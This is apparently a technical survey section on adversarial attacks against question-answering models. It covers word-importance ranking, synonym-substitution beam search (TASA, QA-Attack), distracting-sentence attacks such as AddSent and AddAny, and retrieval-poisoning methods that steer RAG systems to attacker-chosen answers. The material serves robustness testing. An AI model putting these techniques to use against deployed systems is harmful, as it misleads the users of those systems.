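### Attention weights

Masking and deletion need a separate query for every word. With attention weights, an attacker can rank all the words after a single pass through a model. A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and current language models, updates each token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights set the proportions. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights.

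A tester without access to the target model's internals can rank words using attention weights from another model. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) does this for text classification. This approach saves queries and avoids scoring words on text with parts deleted or masked. How well the ranking works depends on whether the two models attend to similar words.

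A model's attention weights can be a misleading guide to which words it relies on. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) tested whether attention predicts how much the probability of a model's response falls when parts of the input are removed. Attention averaged over all heads predicted this poorly for the language model Phi-3.5-mini, because different heads serve different functions. For a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head put high weights on the three distances he had scored from, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text.

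Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learned how much weight to give each attention head, using 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each. The weighted combination was about as accurate as running many removals on every new example. Training requires about 64,000 forward passes, but scoring another passage then takes less than half the time of a single forward pass.

### Gradients and attribution

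A tester with white-box access can also rank words by their gradients, which a single backward pass computes for every word. In Yoo and colleagues' comparison, masking and deletion matched or beat gradients in 12 of 15 cases, so a tester with only black-box access is at little disadvantage.

A gradient at the original input can miss a word's influence. If the model is already almost certain, a tiny change may have no visible effect, even though removing the word would. Integrated gradients, a method of *attribution* (dividing a prediction among the parts of the input), deal with this by starting from an uninformative baseline *x′*, such as a row of padding symbols, and moving in small steps to the real input *x*. At each step the method computes the gradient, and it then averages the results:

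IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the probability of the answer, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in probability.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, used this method to find the question words that models depend on. Their most direct test was on a model that answers questions about images. They built phrases with no content, such as "in not a lot of words", from words with high attributions and put them in front of the questions. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 19% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly with each of three such phrases. Three similar phrases built from words with low attributions, such as "tell me", lowered accuracy only to 46.9%.

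Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 of Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, which were added to passages for questions that the model QANet had answered correctly. The attack failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time when it contained one. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", adding "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" had no effect, but changing "Bracco" to "Melfi" made the attack work.

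This is weaker evidence than the prefix experiment. A sentence that repeats more of the question may be more distracting regardless of attribution, and a fair control would restore a low-attribution word instead. In three of the five repaired attacks printed in the paper, the sentence also moved to the start of the passage. Still, the result suggests starting a keyword list with the passage words that match the question words with the highest attributions.

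Later comparisons disagree about how useful gradients are. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) looked for words that an attack had already changed, and gradient attribution ranked them higher than the other heuristics did. Attention rollout, which follows attention through all the layers, did notably worse on word-level attacks. But *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) found that integrated gradients and the attention of a single last-layer head were of little use for telling whether a language model had answered from the passage or from memory.

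The two studies address different questions, and the one by Sun and colleagues is more relevant to choosing words in an unaltered passage. When the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, the masking scores typically removed only about 20% of the uncertainty about which of the two it had used, compared with about 9% for integrated gradients and attention. The quality of the masking scores also varied widely between models and datasets. The best method overall selected the attention head that most favoured the model's answer over its rival, which fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that some heads are far more informative than others.

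### Adding attention and deletion scores

QA-Attack combines two word rankings, one based on attention and the other on deletion. To get the attention scores, it passes the question and passage through UnifiedQA, a version of the language model T5 trained for question answering, and averages the attention weights over all layers and heads. To get the deletion scores, it removes each word from the passage in turn and records how much the answer's log probability falls. It then normalises each set of scores, adds the two scores for each word and selects the five words with the highest totals.

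Adding the two scores favours words that do fairly well on both. A word with normalised scores of 0.6 and 0.6 totals 1.2, so it ranks above a word with 0.9 and 0.1, which totals 1.0.

The published formula for deletion gives a score that can be positive or negative, like the masking score, but the algorithm takes the absolute value. A word would then also rank highly if deleting it made the model much *more* confident. Such a word may already be distracting the model, and replacing it could help the model find the answer.

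Li and colleagues compared the combined ranking with attention alone and deletion alone on SQuAD and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The combined ranking produced the strongest attack for every number of selected words they tested. On SQuAD, giving more weight to attention weakened the attack slightly, while giving more weight to deletion weakened it considerably, so attention seems to have contributed more.

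That result is surprising, given how poorly averaged attention did for Phi-3.5-mini. One possible reason is that the UnifiedQA version of T5 is also one of QA-Attack's targets. When it is the target, the attention scores come from the model being attacked. They may be a worse guide to which words an unrelated model relies on.

Another possible reason is that the ranking picks words whose replacement changes the correct answer. In SQuAD passages, 36% of the words that QA-Attack changed were pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and other words outside the classes of noun, verb, adjective and adverb. Cao and colleagues had found that removing shared function words did little harm, but swapping one preposition for another can reverse a statement. Li and colleagues themselves attribute the success of some attacks on yes-or-no questions to edits such as changing "always" to "sometimes", which can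 invert the correct answer. Such edits are not answer-preserving, and the comparison of rankings did not use human readers to exclude them.

### Words that matter only together

Scoring one word at a time can miss words that back each other up. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.90 on the original passage and 0.30 with two particular words masked. The effect of masking just one of them depends on how the model uses them:

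| | Confidence with one word masked | Masking score of each word | Integrated gradient of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| The model needs both words | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If the model needs only one of the two words, masking them one at a time gives both a score of zero, and the attack may never try them. If the model needs both, each gets the full 0.60, and an attack that has already changed one may use its second edit on the other, which no longer matters.

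Integrated gradients can be computed here by representing the two words as variables, x₁ and x₂, that run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). If either word is enough to raise the model's confidence from 0.3 to 0.9, the simplest formula for the confidence is 0.3 + 0.6(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂). Its gradient for the first word is 0.6(1 − x₂), which averages 0.30 as both variables increase together from 0 to 1. If the model needs both words, the formula is 0.3 + 0.6x₁x₂, and the gradient is 0.6x₂, which also averages 0.30. Both words therefore get the same score in either case, so the scores identify the words but don't show whether the attack has to change one or both.

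Masking pairs of words would show the difference. A passage of 137 words has 9,316 pairs, too many for most tests, but a list of five keywords has only ten. Choosing keywords before scoring them therefore makes testing pairs more practical.

### Unnatural text and long passages

A passage with a missing or masked word is unlike ordinary text, so the model may lose confidence because the input looks odd, not because it needed the word. Sun and colleagues suggest this is one reason their masking scores were unstable. Masking a few words that should be irrelevant gives a rough estimate of this effect. If confidence also drops sharply for those words, small differences between the keywords' scores mean little.

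Longer passages require more queries. Scoring every word of an average TriviaQA passage would take 784 queries, plus one for the original, before the attack tried any replacements. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an approach that needs fewer queries. It removes a random half of the passage at a time, then fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities. They used between 32 and 256 removals per example.

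More queries do not guarantee a good ranking either. All the methods that Sun and colleagues tested became less accurate as the text grew longer. When the input contained two long passages, masking and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, regardless of which one the model had used.

### How much the ranking adds

Cao and colleagues also ran their attack with the keywords in random order. BERT's F1 on SQuAD fell from 88.23 to 52.32, compared with 50.87 when the attack ordered them by importance score. The ranking accounted for only about 1.5 of the 37 points lost.

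The design of the attack explains much of this. It allows up to five keyword edits, so if a sentence has three keywords, the attack can edit all three in any order. The order matters only if the search stops early or discards a promising combination. The average also includes the roughly 41% of passages without a keyword edit, where ranking has no effect. If the whole gain came from the other passages, it would average about 2.5 points across them. The distracting sentence may also hide some of the effect, since it can cause a wrong answer whichever keywords the attack has changed.

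For a tester with a short list of keywords, choosing the words matters more than ordering them, and the tester can save queries by not scoring them. This doesn't necessarily apply to a method like QA-Attack, which has to pick five words from a whole passage.

In Yoo and colleagues' tests on Yelp reviews, which are long texts, the benefit of ranking words varied with the synonym database. With HowNet, attacks on BERT succeeded 92.3% of the time when they ranked words by masking score, compared with 72.3% when they used a random order. With WordNet, the rates were 55.3% and 53.9%, and the random order needed only half as many queries. The random order changed more of the words in both cases, 7.5% instead of 4.7% with HowNet and 11.2% instead of 9.0% with WordNet. Ranking can therefore be worthwhile even where it hardly affects the success rate, because each additional edit may alter the meaning.

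Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, chose replacements by simple rules that never query the target model. These attacks still had substantial success rates with about a tenth of the queries. The researchers attribute this to the usual benchmark tasks being too easy and the limits on edits too strict for meaningful comparisons. A small gap between two methods of ranking words on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that they identify the important words equally well.

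## Replacing words and searching for the strongest rewrite

A tester who has chosen the words to change still needs replacements for them, and a way to find the combination that does the most damage. The replacements can matter more than the search. In the attacks on BERT by Yoo and colleagues, ranking the words of Yelp reviews by masking score gave success rates of 55.3% with WordNet and 92.3% with HowNet, as already noted, but only 33.2% with neighbours from adjusted word vectors. A far more thorough search raised these rates only to 67.3%, 95.6% and 42.7%. (The three sources came with different limits on similarity, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the gap between them.)

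### Where the replacements come from

WordNet is a hand-made database that groups words into sets of synonyms. A synonym taken from it may fit a different sense of the original word, as when a railway "station" becomes a "post". WordNet lists words in their base forms, so the attack has to restore tense and number.

The paraphrase database PPDB pairs words and phrases that share a translation in another language. It includes phrases that a dictionary leaves out. But two words can share a translation without meaning the same thing, so some of its pairs are related but not synonymous.

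TextFooler, an attack originally built for text classifiers, replaces words with their neighbours in a word-vector space. Opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" can be neighbours in ordinary word vectors, so TextFooler uses vectors adjusted with lists of synonyms and antonyms to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. This removes many of the worst replacements, but words in neither list, such as most names, can still have misleading neighbours.

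QA-Attack hides the chosen word and uses BERT, a masked language model, to predict a replacement. The replacement is usually grammatical and suits the sentence, but it can change the meaning because BERT predicts it without access to the hidden word. In "Anna Berg ___ the old station", for example, "bought" fits as well as "planned".

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, tested an attack that replaced words with suggestions from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and could also delete words. Human raters judged that only 7% of a sample of its rewrites kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues attribute most of the changed meanings to RoBERTa's suggestions and much of the nonsense to the deletions. Nearly all of the sample came from attacks on a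 classifier trained to resist them, which may have required cruder edits. Even so, rewrites for that classifier and task averaged 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic similarity measure.

*SLAM* (2026), a study of watermarks in machine-written text, compared WordNet swaps with masked-model swaps. It describes the WordNet swaps as awkward and the masked-model swaps as fluent but vaguer than the original. A model that rates text quality gave lower scores to the masked-model swaps, but that attack also changed more words because it never had to skip one for lack of a synonym.

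A large language model can instead paraphrase a whole sentence, changing both its structure and its words. The text stays fluent, but the paraphrase may omit details, such as the 105 receptions in the Broncos passage, or add qualifications. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) analysed successful rewrites of claims sent to fact-checking systems. The rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much more predictable to a language model, with perplexities of 73 to 111 compared with 207 for the originals. They also contained more words like "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Such words are a problem in a test based on confidence, because they can give the question-answering model a good reason to be less confident.

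### Building a rewrite one keyword at a time

TASA, the attack by Cao and colleagues, takes synonyms from both WordNet and PPDB. It edits the keywords of the answer sentence in order of their importance scores:

1. Look up the synonyms of the first keyword and give each the keyword's inflection, so that "plan" becomes "planned" to match "designed".
2. Put each synonym into the sentence, run the target model on the whole passage, and compute the confidence drop from the original.
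3. Keep the five variants with the largest drops.
4. Replace the next keyword in each of these five, score all the results, and again keep the best five.
5. Stop when every variant kept has a drop of at least 0.2, when no keywords remain, or after five replacements.

This is a beam search, and the number of variants kept is the beam size. A greedy search keeps only one.

Take the railway station example again: the answer sentence is "Anna Berg designed the old station in 1902", and the model starts with a confidence of 0.90. The probabilities below are invented, and the beam size is two to keep the example short. The first round replaces "designed":

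| First round | Confidence | Drop | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| created | 0.74 | 0.16 | yes |
| planned | 0.78 | 0.12 | yes |
| devised | 0.84 | 0.06 | no |

Neither drop reaches 0.2, so the search moves on to "station":

| Second round | Confidence | Drop | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| created … depot | 0.73 | 0.17 | no |
| created … terminal | 0.71 | 0.19 | no |
| planned … depot | 0.58 | 0.32 | yes |
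| planned … terminal | 0.66 | 0.24 | yes |

Both surviving variants exceed the threshold, so the search ends with "Anna Berg planned the old depot in 1902". A greedy search would have kept only "created" after the first round. Its best result in the second round would have been 0.71, just short of the threshold, and it would have gone on to change "old". The beam search did better because it also kept "planned", which was weaker than "created" in the first round but worked well with "depot". The beam search scored seven variants, while the greedy search would have scored five by the same point.

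Testing every possible rewrite is feasible only for very short lists of keywords and synonyms. Two keywords, one with three synonyms and the other with two, allow 4 × 3 − 1 = 11 different rewrites, including those that change only one word. Five keywords with ten synonyms each allow 11⁵ − 1 = 161,050. A beam search of size five would score at most 210 of these and a greedy search 50, but neither is sure to find the best one.

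The model in the example still answers "Anna Berg" when its confidence has fallen to 0.58. TASA can stop there because it then adds a distracting sentence. A tester who uses only synonyms should probably ignore the threshold and keep replacing words until the answer changes or the permitted edits run out.

### The effect of synonym edits alone

Cao and colleagues also ran TASA without the distracting sentence. BERT's F1 on the resulting passages was 67.68, compared with 88.23 on the original SQuAD development set. The 20.55-point difference is not a like-for-like loss, because the first score covers 5,646 rewritten examples and the second covers all 10,570 originals.

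The smaller set excludes an example if its answer sentence shares no suitable word with the question, if the shared words have no synonyms, or if every rewrite fails the later quality checks. The remaining half is not a random sample, because its answer sentences repeat words from the question. That probably makes the original versions easier than average for a model that relies on matching words. If so, the true loss on these examples is larger than 20.55 points.

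The published numbers don't include BERT's original F1 on the 5,646 examples, but it must have been between 77.97 and 100. The lower limit assumes perfect scores on the other 4,924 examples. Synonym edits therefore lowered F1 on the 5,646 examples by between 10.3 and 32.3 points. If BERT originally had the same F1 on both groups, and the attack left the examples it couldn't rewrite unchanged, F1 on the full development set would fall to about 77.3.

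Some of that loss comes from BERT's errors and some from edits that changed the correct answer. But if the synonym-only run also used the 0.2 threshold, the search often stopped before finding the strongest rewrite, so the loss could have been larger.

To compare sources of synonyms, Cao and colleagues repeated the full attack with one source at a time:

| Synonyms from | BERT's F1 | Perplexity | Rewritten examples |
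|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet and PPDB | 50.87 | 41.15 | 9,559 |
| WordNet only | 54.12 | 41.15 | 9,262 |
| PPDB only | 56.35 | 37.19 | 9,482 |

Substitutions from WordNet produced a stronger attack than those from PPDB, but less fluent text. The original passages, the baseline for fluency, had a perplexity of 33.25. Using both sources made the attack stronger than using either alone, presumably because the search had more variants to choose from. All three runs included the distracting sentence, which probably narrows the differences between them.

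Larger beams lowered F1 further and yielded more usable examples, but Cao and colleagues saw little gain beyond five and settled on that size. A beam of five also produces up to five finished rewrites for the later quality checks, so an attempt can still succeed if one rewrite fails them.

### TextFooler and longer passages

For comparison, Cao and colleagues adapted TextFooler to passages. They let it change any word outside the gold answer and used the answer's probability to decide when to stop. On 7,919 SQuAD examples, it lowered BERT's F1 to 78.18. The F1 of SpanBERT, a larger model with better pre-training for selecting spans, fell only from 94.00 to 88.08.

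Results on other datasets help show whether passage length matters. The last column below covers examples where TASA could edit keywords but couldn't build a distracting sentence. These make up between 9% and 20% of its rewrites on each dataset. As before, the columns cover different sets of examples.

| Dataset | Average passage length (tokens) | BERT's F1, original | TextFooler | TASA, keyword edits only |
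|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 137 | 88.23 | 78.18 | 63.48 |
| Natural Questions | 153 | 79.28 | 63.08 | 62.97 |
| HotpotQA | 232 | 75.70 | 47.76 | 46.91 |
| NewsQA | 599 | 65.57 | 58.34 | 47.80 |
| TriviaQA | 784 | 65.42 | 57.39 | 54.42 |

TextFooler lowered BERT's score by only 7 or 8 points on the two datasets with long passages, compared with 10 to 28 on the others. Cao and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to passage length, since a few edits are a small part of a long text and the model's attention to each word falls as the number of words grows.

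Dilution can't fully explain the effect. BERT processes at most 512 tokens at once, fewer than the average NewsQA passage contains, so its attention can't keep spreading thinner as passages get longer. A long passage may also state the answer more than once, so that editing one sentence leaves the other statements intact. And BERT gets many NewsQA questions wrong even without an attack, which leaves less room for an attack to lower its performance.

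Passage length is a poor predictor of how much damage an attack does. Both attacks did more damage on HotpotQA than on SQuAD, even though HotpotQA's passages are longer. Keyword edits alone caused a drop of 17.8 points on NewsQA and 16.3 on Natural Questions, whose passages are much shorter. It seems clear that a limit of five edits is more restrictive for an attack that searches a whole article than for one whose target sentence is already identified.

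### QA-Attack's results

QA-Attack, by Li and colleagues, selects five words from anywhere in the passage and gets two replacements for each from BERT. It generates all its candidates in a single round, discards those that leave the model's answer unchanged, and returns the one with the largest gap in the model's output scores. It isn't clear how many words each candidate changes. The pseudocode replaces one word at a time, which makes ten candidates, but according to the text, the attack typically modifies five. If it can combine replacements freely, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 candidates.

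Li and colleagues varied the number of replacements per word. These are F1 scores for T5:

| Dataset | No attack | One candidate | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.9 | 8.52 | 4.67 | 2.17 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 81.3 | 14.72 | 9.13 | 7.26 |
| BoolQ | 85.2 | 19.22 | 15.16 | 11.43 |
| NarrativeQA | 67.5 | 7.63 | 5.61 | 3.71 |
| NewsQA | 66.8 | 10.66 | 3.61 | 3.27 |

More candidates made the attack stronger on every dataset, as expected. The scores are hard to believe, and several errors in the paper make them harder to trust.

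The BoolQ score for two candidates is 15.16 here but 8.64 in the paper's main comparison, which lists 15.16 for a different attack, T3. In the 2024 preprint, Li and colleagues reported identical BoolQ results for BERT and LongT5, a version of T5 for long inputs, under each of three attacks. The journal version reports a separate LongT5 F1 of 17.67 for QA-Attack, but LongT5's results under TextFooler and T3 still match BERT's exactly. Exact match is also often higher than F1, for example 13.31 against 6.42 for BERT on SQuAD, which is impossible under the usual definitions because every exact match has an F1 of 100.

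The same attacks look far stronger in the experiments by Li and colleagues than in those by Cao and colleagues. Against BERT on SQuAD, TextFooler lowers F1 to 23.04 in Li and colleagues' paper but only to 78.18 in Cao and colleagues', and TASA lowers it to 15.27 and 50.87 respectively. Li and colleagues may have scored only successful attacks. Their algorithm returns a rewrite only if the answer has changed, so the average F1 over those rewrites would be low even if the attack rarely worked. It is therefore safest to use the table as evidence of the direction of the effect but not its size.

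The journal version also compares BERT's suggestions with those from WordNet and HowNet, on two models and three datasets. BERT's suggestions did the most damage in five of the six comparisons, although the paper describes them as consistently the most damaging. The exception was T5 on NarrativeQA, where WordNet did more harm. The largest gap was on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where T5 scored 8.64 with BERT's suggestions and 21.63 with WordNet's. A masked language model like BERT can suggest words with a different meaning, so part of its apparent strength may come from edits that change the correct answer.

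### What a search costs

The number of queries depends mostly on whether the search decides in advance what order to edit the words in. For a text with W words and T replacements per word, a search that ranks the words once and then edits them in that order needs about W × T queries. A full greedy search reconsiders every remaining word after each edit, so it needs about W² × T queries. A full beam search multiplies this by the beam size.

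Yoo and colleagues measured the difference by attacking BERT with WordNet synonyms, on Yelp reviews and on much shorter movie reviews. One of the search methods they tested was particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a population of 60 rewrites and repeatedly mutates and recombines them.

| Search | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | Movie reviews: success | Movie reviews: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
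| Fixed order, by masking score | 55.3% | 232 | 55.6% | 40 |
| Full greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Full beam, size 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

The full beam search gained ten points on short texts with about 260 extra queries, but needed more than 9,000 to gain twelve points on long ones. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed order for long inputs or limited query budgets, and beam search or particle swarm optimisation otherwise.

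TASA's search takes fewer queries than the "full beam" rows suggest, because it keeps several variants but edits the keywords in a fixed order. With three keywords and four synonyms each, it scores 4 + 16 + 20 = 40 variants and makes four more queries for the original confidence and the importance scores. The total stays low because TASA edits only a few keywords in one sentence. By comparison, QA-Attack needs around 137 queries on an average SQuAD passage just to rank the words by deletion.

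Li and colleagues report running times instead of query counts. QA-Attack took 10.61 seconds per SQuAD example, and TASA took 15.82. At 10.61 seconds each, QA-Attack would need about 31 hours for the SQuAD development set. It is puzzling that QA-Attack took only 8.32 seconds per example on NewsQA, whose passages are over four times as long, because its deletion ranking should take longer with every added word.

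A small query budget saves money but can make the target model look more robust than it is, so a result such as "BERT withstood 60% of attacks" means little without the number of queries allowed. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used a large budget to attack models that rank passages or rate responses. Their beam search tested 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or up to 131,072 candidates per text.

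### Learned rewriting and recent attacks on passages

A tester who plans to attack thousands of examples can train a model to choose good substitutions instead of searching afresh each time. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the SNLI dataset, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.03% with an average of 13 queries per example. Without the training, the same attack reduced it to 5.73% with 18 queries. Some methods that use only the final label reduced accuracy further, but they needed 1,000 queries and changed the original meaning more. Entailment examples have only about a sentence to edit, so attacks on passages may need more queries.

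Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Silent Saboteur*, use reinforcement learning to alter documents that a retrieval system might fetch. The goal is to get the document retrieved and steer the system to an answer the attacker has chosen. Their method, ReGENT, substitutes words one at a time. The substitutes need not be synonyms, since the candidates include keywords from the question and other words that raise the document's relevance. The reward increases when the document becomes more relevant to the question and has more influence on the language model's response, and decreases if the text drifts too far from the original. With one altered document in a collection of more than 8.8 million, ReGENT succeeded nearly half the time.

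*Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes TPARAG, the closest recent match to a confidence-lowering search, which is also designed for retrieval systems. A small language model first rewrites a passage, and the attack records the most probable alternatives for each token. It then swaps in some of these alternatives, mainly for tokens of the same type as the answer, such as names or dates. It discards versions that are no longer similar enough to the question, keeps the remaining one that gives the correct answer the lowest probability, and repeats the process from there. The attacker's own model computes this probability, so the attack doesn't need access to the target's model.

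On 100 questions from Natural Questions, the strongest version of TPARAG without access to the target system lowered exact match from 82 to 45 and F1 from 88.0 to 55.2. On PopQA, a set of questions about less famous subjects, exact match fell from 92 to 7. However, TPARAG is not an answer-preserving attack. It prompts the model to replace words so that the passage prevents the correct answer, and a person who read only the altered passage might well answer wrongly too.

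Li, Zhang and Zhang count the generation part of the attack as successful if a rewritten passage lowers the correct answer's probability at all. By that standard, the attack that left exact match at 45 on Natural Questions succeeded 100% of the time.

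## Adding a sentence that competes with the answer

Rewording the answer sentence lowers the gold answer's own score. A tester can also leave that sentence unchanged and add another containing a wrong answer that the model scores highly. The model's confidence in the gold answer then falls because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one.

### How a rival takes probability from the gold answer

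Suppose the gold answer scores 3, its best rival in the passage scores 1, and all other spans together contribute 1 to the sum of exponentials. The probability of the gold answer is

e³ / (e³ + e¹ + 1) = 20.09 / 23.80 = 0.84

Now the tester adds a sentence with a span that scores 3.5. The gold answer still scores 3, but the sum has a new term:

e³ / (e³ + e¹ + 1 + e³·⁵) = 20.09 / 56.92 = 0.35

The new span has a probability of 0.58, so the model returns it. To reach the same 0.35 confidence by rewording alone, the tester would have to lower the gold answer's score from 3 to about 0.7.

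As long as the added sentence *s* leaves the original scores unchanged, every span in the original passage loses the same proportion of its probability. If *d* is the total probability of all spans that touch the added sentence, then

P(a | q, c + s) = P(a | q, c) × (1 − d)

In the example, 0.84 × (1 − 0.58) = 0.35.

Real scores do move a little, because the vector for each word depends on all the others. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured such shifts in language models in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They gave the models an unhelpful sentence, such as "Japan is in Asia", and then asked for a simple fact, such as the continent Greece is on. The score of the distracting word ("Asia") rose consistently, and its probability could grow by a factor of 10 to 100. Even a single random word had this effect. The score of the correct word changed much less. In most of the models it fell slightly after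 unrelated text, and text on the same topic could raise it. These models answered from memory, so the shifts may differ in size when a model answers from a passage.

### AddSent and AddOneSent

AddSent, Jia and Liang's main method, builds the distracting sentence from the question. Their example is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. *Change what the question asks.* AddSent replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with near neighbours in a word-vector space. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
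2. *Pick a fake answer of the same type.* The method sorts answers into 26 types and has one fixed fake answer for each. Here it is "Central Park".
3. *Turn the result into a statement.* About 50 hand-written grammar rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. *Correct and check the sentence.* Five crowdworkers each edit it, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer. AddSent then tries the remaining versions on the target model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

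The finished sentence is about a different network and market, so it doesn't answer the question. But it shares the words "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution" with the question, so a model that relies on matching words can give "Central Park" a high score.

AddOneSent picks one of AddSent's candidate sentences at random, without querying the model. It therefore measures the effect of a typical distracting sentence, while AddSent measures the effect of the most damaging of up to five.

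### AddAny's word-by-word search

AddAny drops the requirement that the added text make sense. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever gives the lowest expected F1:

expected F1 = Σ_b P(b | q, c + s) × F1(b, a)

The sum runs over all answers *b* that the model might give. Suppose the gold answer is "movement of the monsoon trough", and the model assigns it a probability of 0.5, "monsoon trough" 0.3 and unrelated answers 0.2. The shorter phrase has an F1 of 0.67, so the expected F1 is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.70.

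This objective differs from lowering confidence. If a change moved another 0.3 of the probability from the full phrase to the shorter one, confidence in the gold answer would drop from 0.5 to 0.2, but expected F1 would drop only from 0.70 to 0.60. AddAny therefore gains little by pushing the model towards a partly correct answer.

The search stops once the model's top answer shares no word with the gold answer. If that hasn't happened after three rounds, AddAny starts four more random strings and searches for up to three more rounds. For an eleven-word question, each round tries about 31 words in each of ten positions, so one question can take about 5,600 queries.

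Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) give an example of the resulting text in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*. The question is what was absent from phlogiston theory, an old account of burning, and the correct answer is "air". After AddAny appended "theory ? absent ? week ran we absent absent chief", BERT answered "buoyancy", a word from the original passage.

### Results from 2017 and later

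Jia and Liang tested sixteen models, all older than BERT, on 1,000 SQuAD questions. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to 46.6 under AddOneSent. Adding a single random sentence therefore accounts for about 29 of the 39 points lost under AddSent, and choosing the worst sentence accounts for about 10.

AddAny lowered average F1 to 6.7 across the four models it was tested on. A variant that chose only from common words, without deliberately adding words from the question, lowered it to 46.1. Much of AddAny's effect therefore comes from repeating the question's words.

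When a model went from right to wrong under AddSent, its new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The calculation above predicts this if the rival's score is high enough. BiDAF sometimes returned a very long span instead. It chooses the first and last words independently, so it could take the first from the original text and the last from the added sentence.

The same explanation fits the cases where the models resisted the attack. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble (a group of BiDAF models that answer together) still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. Such a match probably gives the correct answer a higher score. Short questions were also safer. AddSent has to change at least one word, which in a short question may leave too little overlap for the fake answer to score well.

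Later models did better but remained vulnerable. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AddSent lowered the F1 of the smaller version of BERT from 88.4 to 49.9, and that of ERNIE 2.0, a stronger model from Baidu, from 92.5 to 64.8. Cao and colleagues report a much higher F1 for BERT under AddSent, 64.58. They used 3,560 AddSent examples, so they probably scored each distracting sentence separately instead of counting only the lowest score for each question.

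*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports that ELECTRA-base, a model about the size of BERT, had an exact match of 85.46 on SQuAD and 68.90 on AddSent. Larger language models can also lose accuracy. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), adding four fake paragraphs to questions that require combining several facts lowered GPT-4's F1 from 91.1 to 77.0.

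### TASA's distracting sentence

TASA builds its distracting sentence from the answer sentence instead of the question. It keeps the keywords that the answer sentence shares with the question, replaces other nouns and names with random ones of the same kind, and then swaps the gold answer for a fake one. At each step, a beam search keeps the versions that most reduce the model's confidence in the gold answer. TASA then appends the best version to the end of the passage.

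For the earlier question about the Moscone Center, a distracting sentence might be "The annual Book Fair was held at the Lincoln Center located in Denver." It keeps "located" but describes a different building, so San Francisco is still the only correct answer.

The method can fail if the question contains no name to replace. In "Who designed the old railway station?", the words "designed", "old" and "station" are all keywords, so TASA keeps them. It could then use "Anna Berg designed the old station in 1902" to produce "Carl Lund designed the old station in 1874", which would leave a reader with two possible answers. TASA wouldn't detect this, because it checks only the reworded answer sentence, on the assumption that the added one can't affect the gold answer.

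Adding the sentence without rewording anything lowered BERT's F1 on SQuAD from 88.23 to 70.91. Synonym edits alone gave 67.68, and the run combining both edits gave 50.87. The combined drop is close to the sum of the separate drops, but that doesn't establish that the effects add up, because the averages cover different sets of passages and only half of those in the combined run received both edits.

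Cao and colleagues also report scores for each group of passages, so the effect on the roughly 4,800 that received both edits can be calculated, assuming that passages suited to only one of the edits scored the same in each run.

| Edit to the same passages | BERT's F1 |
|---|---|
| Synonyms only | 68.4 |
| Distracting sentence only | 71.6 |
| Both | 33.0 |

BERT's original F1 on these passages isn't published, but it can't have been above 100. Even at 100, the two edits' separate losses would be 31.6 and 28.4 points, which together would leave an F1 of 40.0. The actual F1 with both edits was 33.0, so combining them lowered F1 by more than the sum of their separate effects.

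One reason is that each edit can narrow the gap between the gold answer and its rival without closing it. In the earlier numerical example, suppose synonyms lower the gold score from 3 to 2, and the distracting span scores 2.5:

| | Gold answer | Distracting span | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | – | correct |
| Synonyms only | 0.67 | – | correct |
| Distracting sentence only | 0.56 | 0.34 | correct |
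| Both | 0.32 | 0.52 | wrong |

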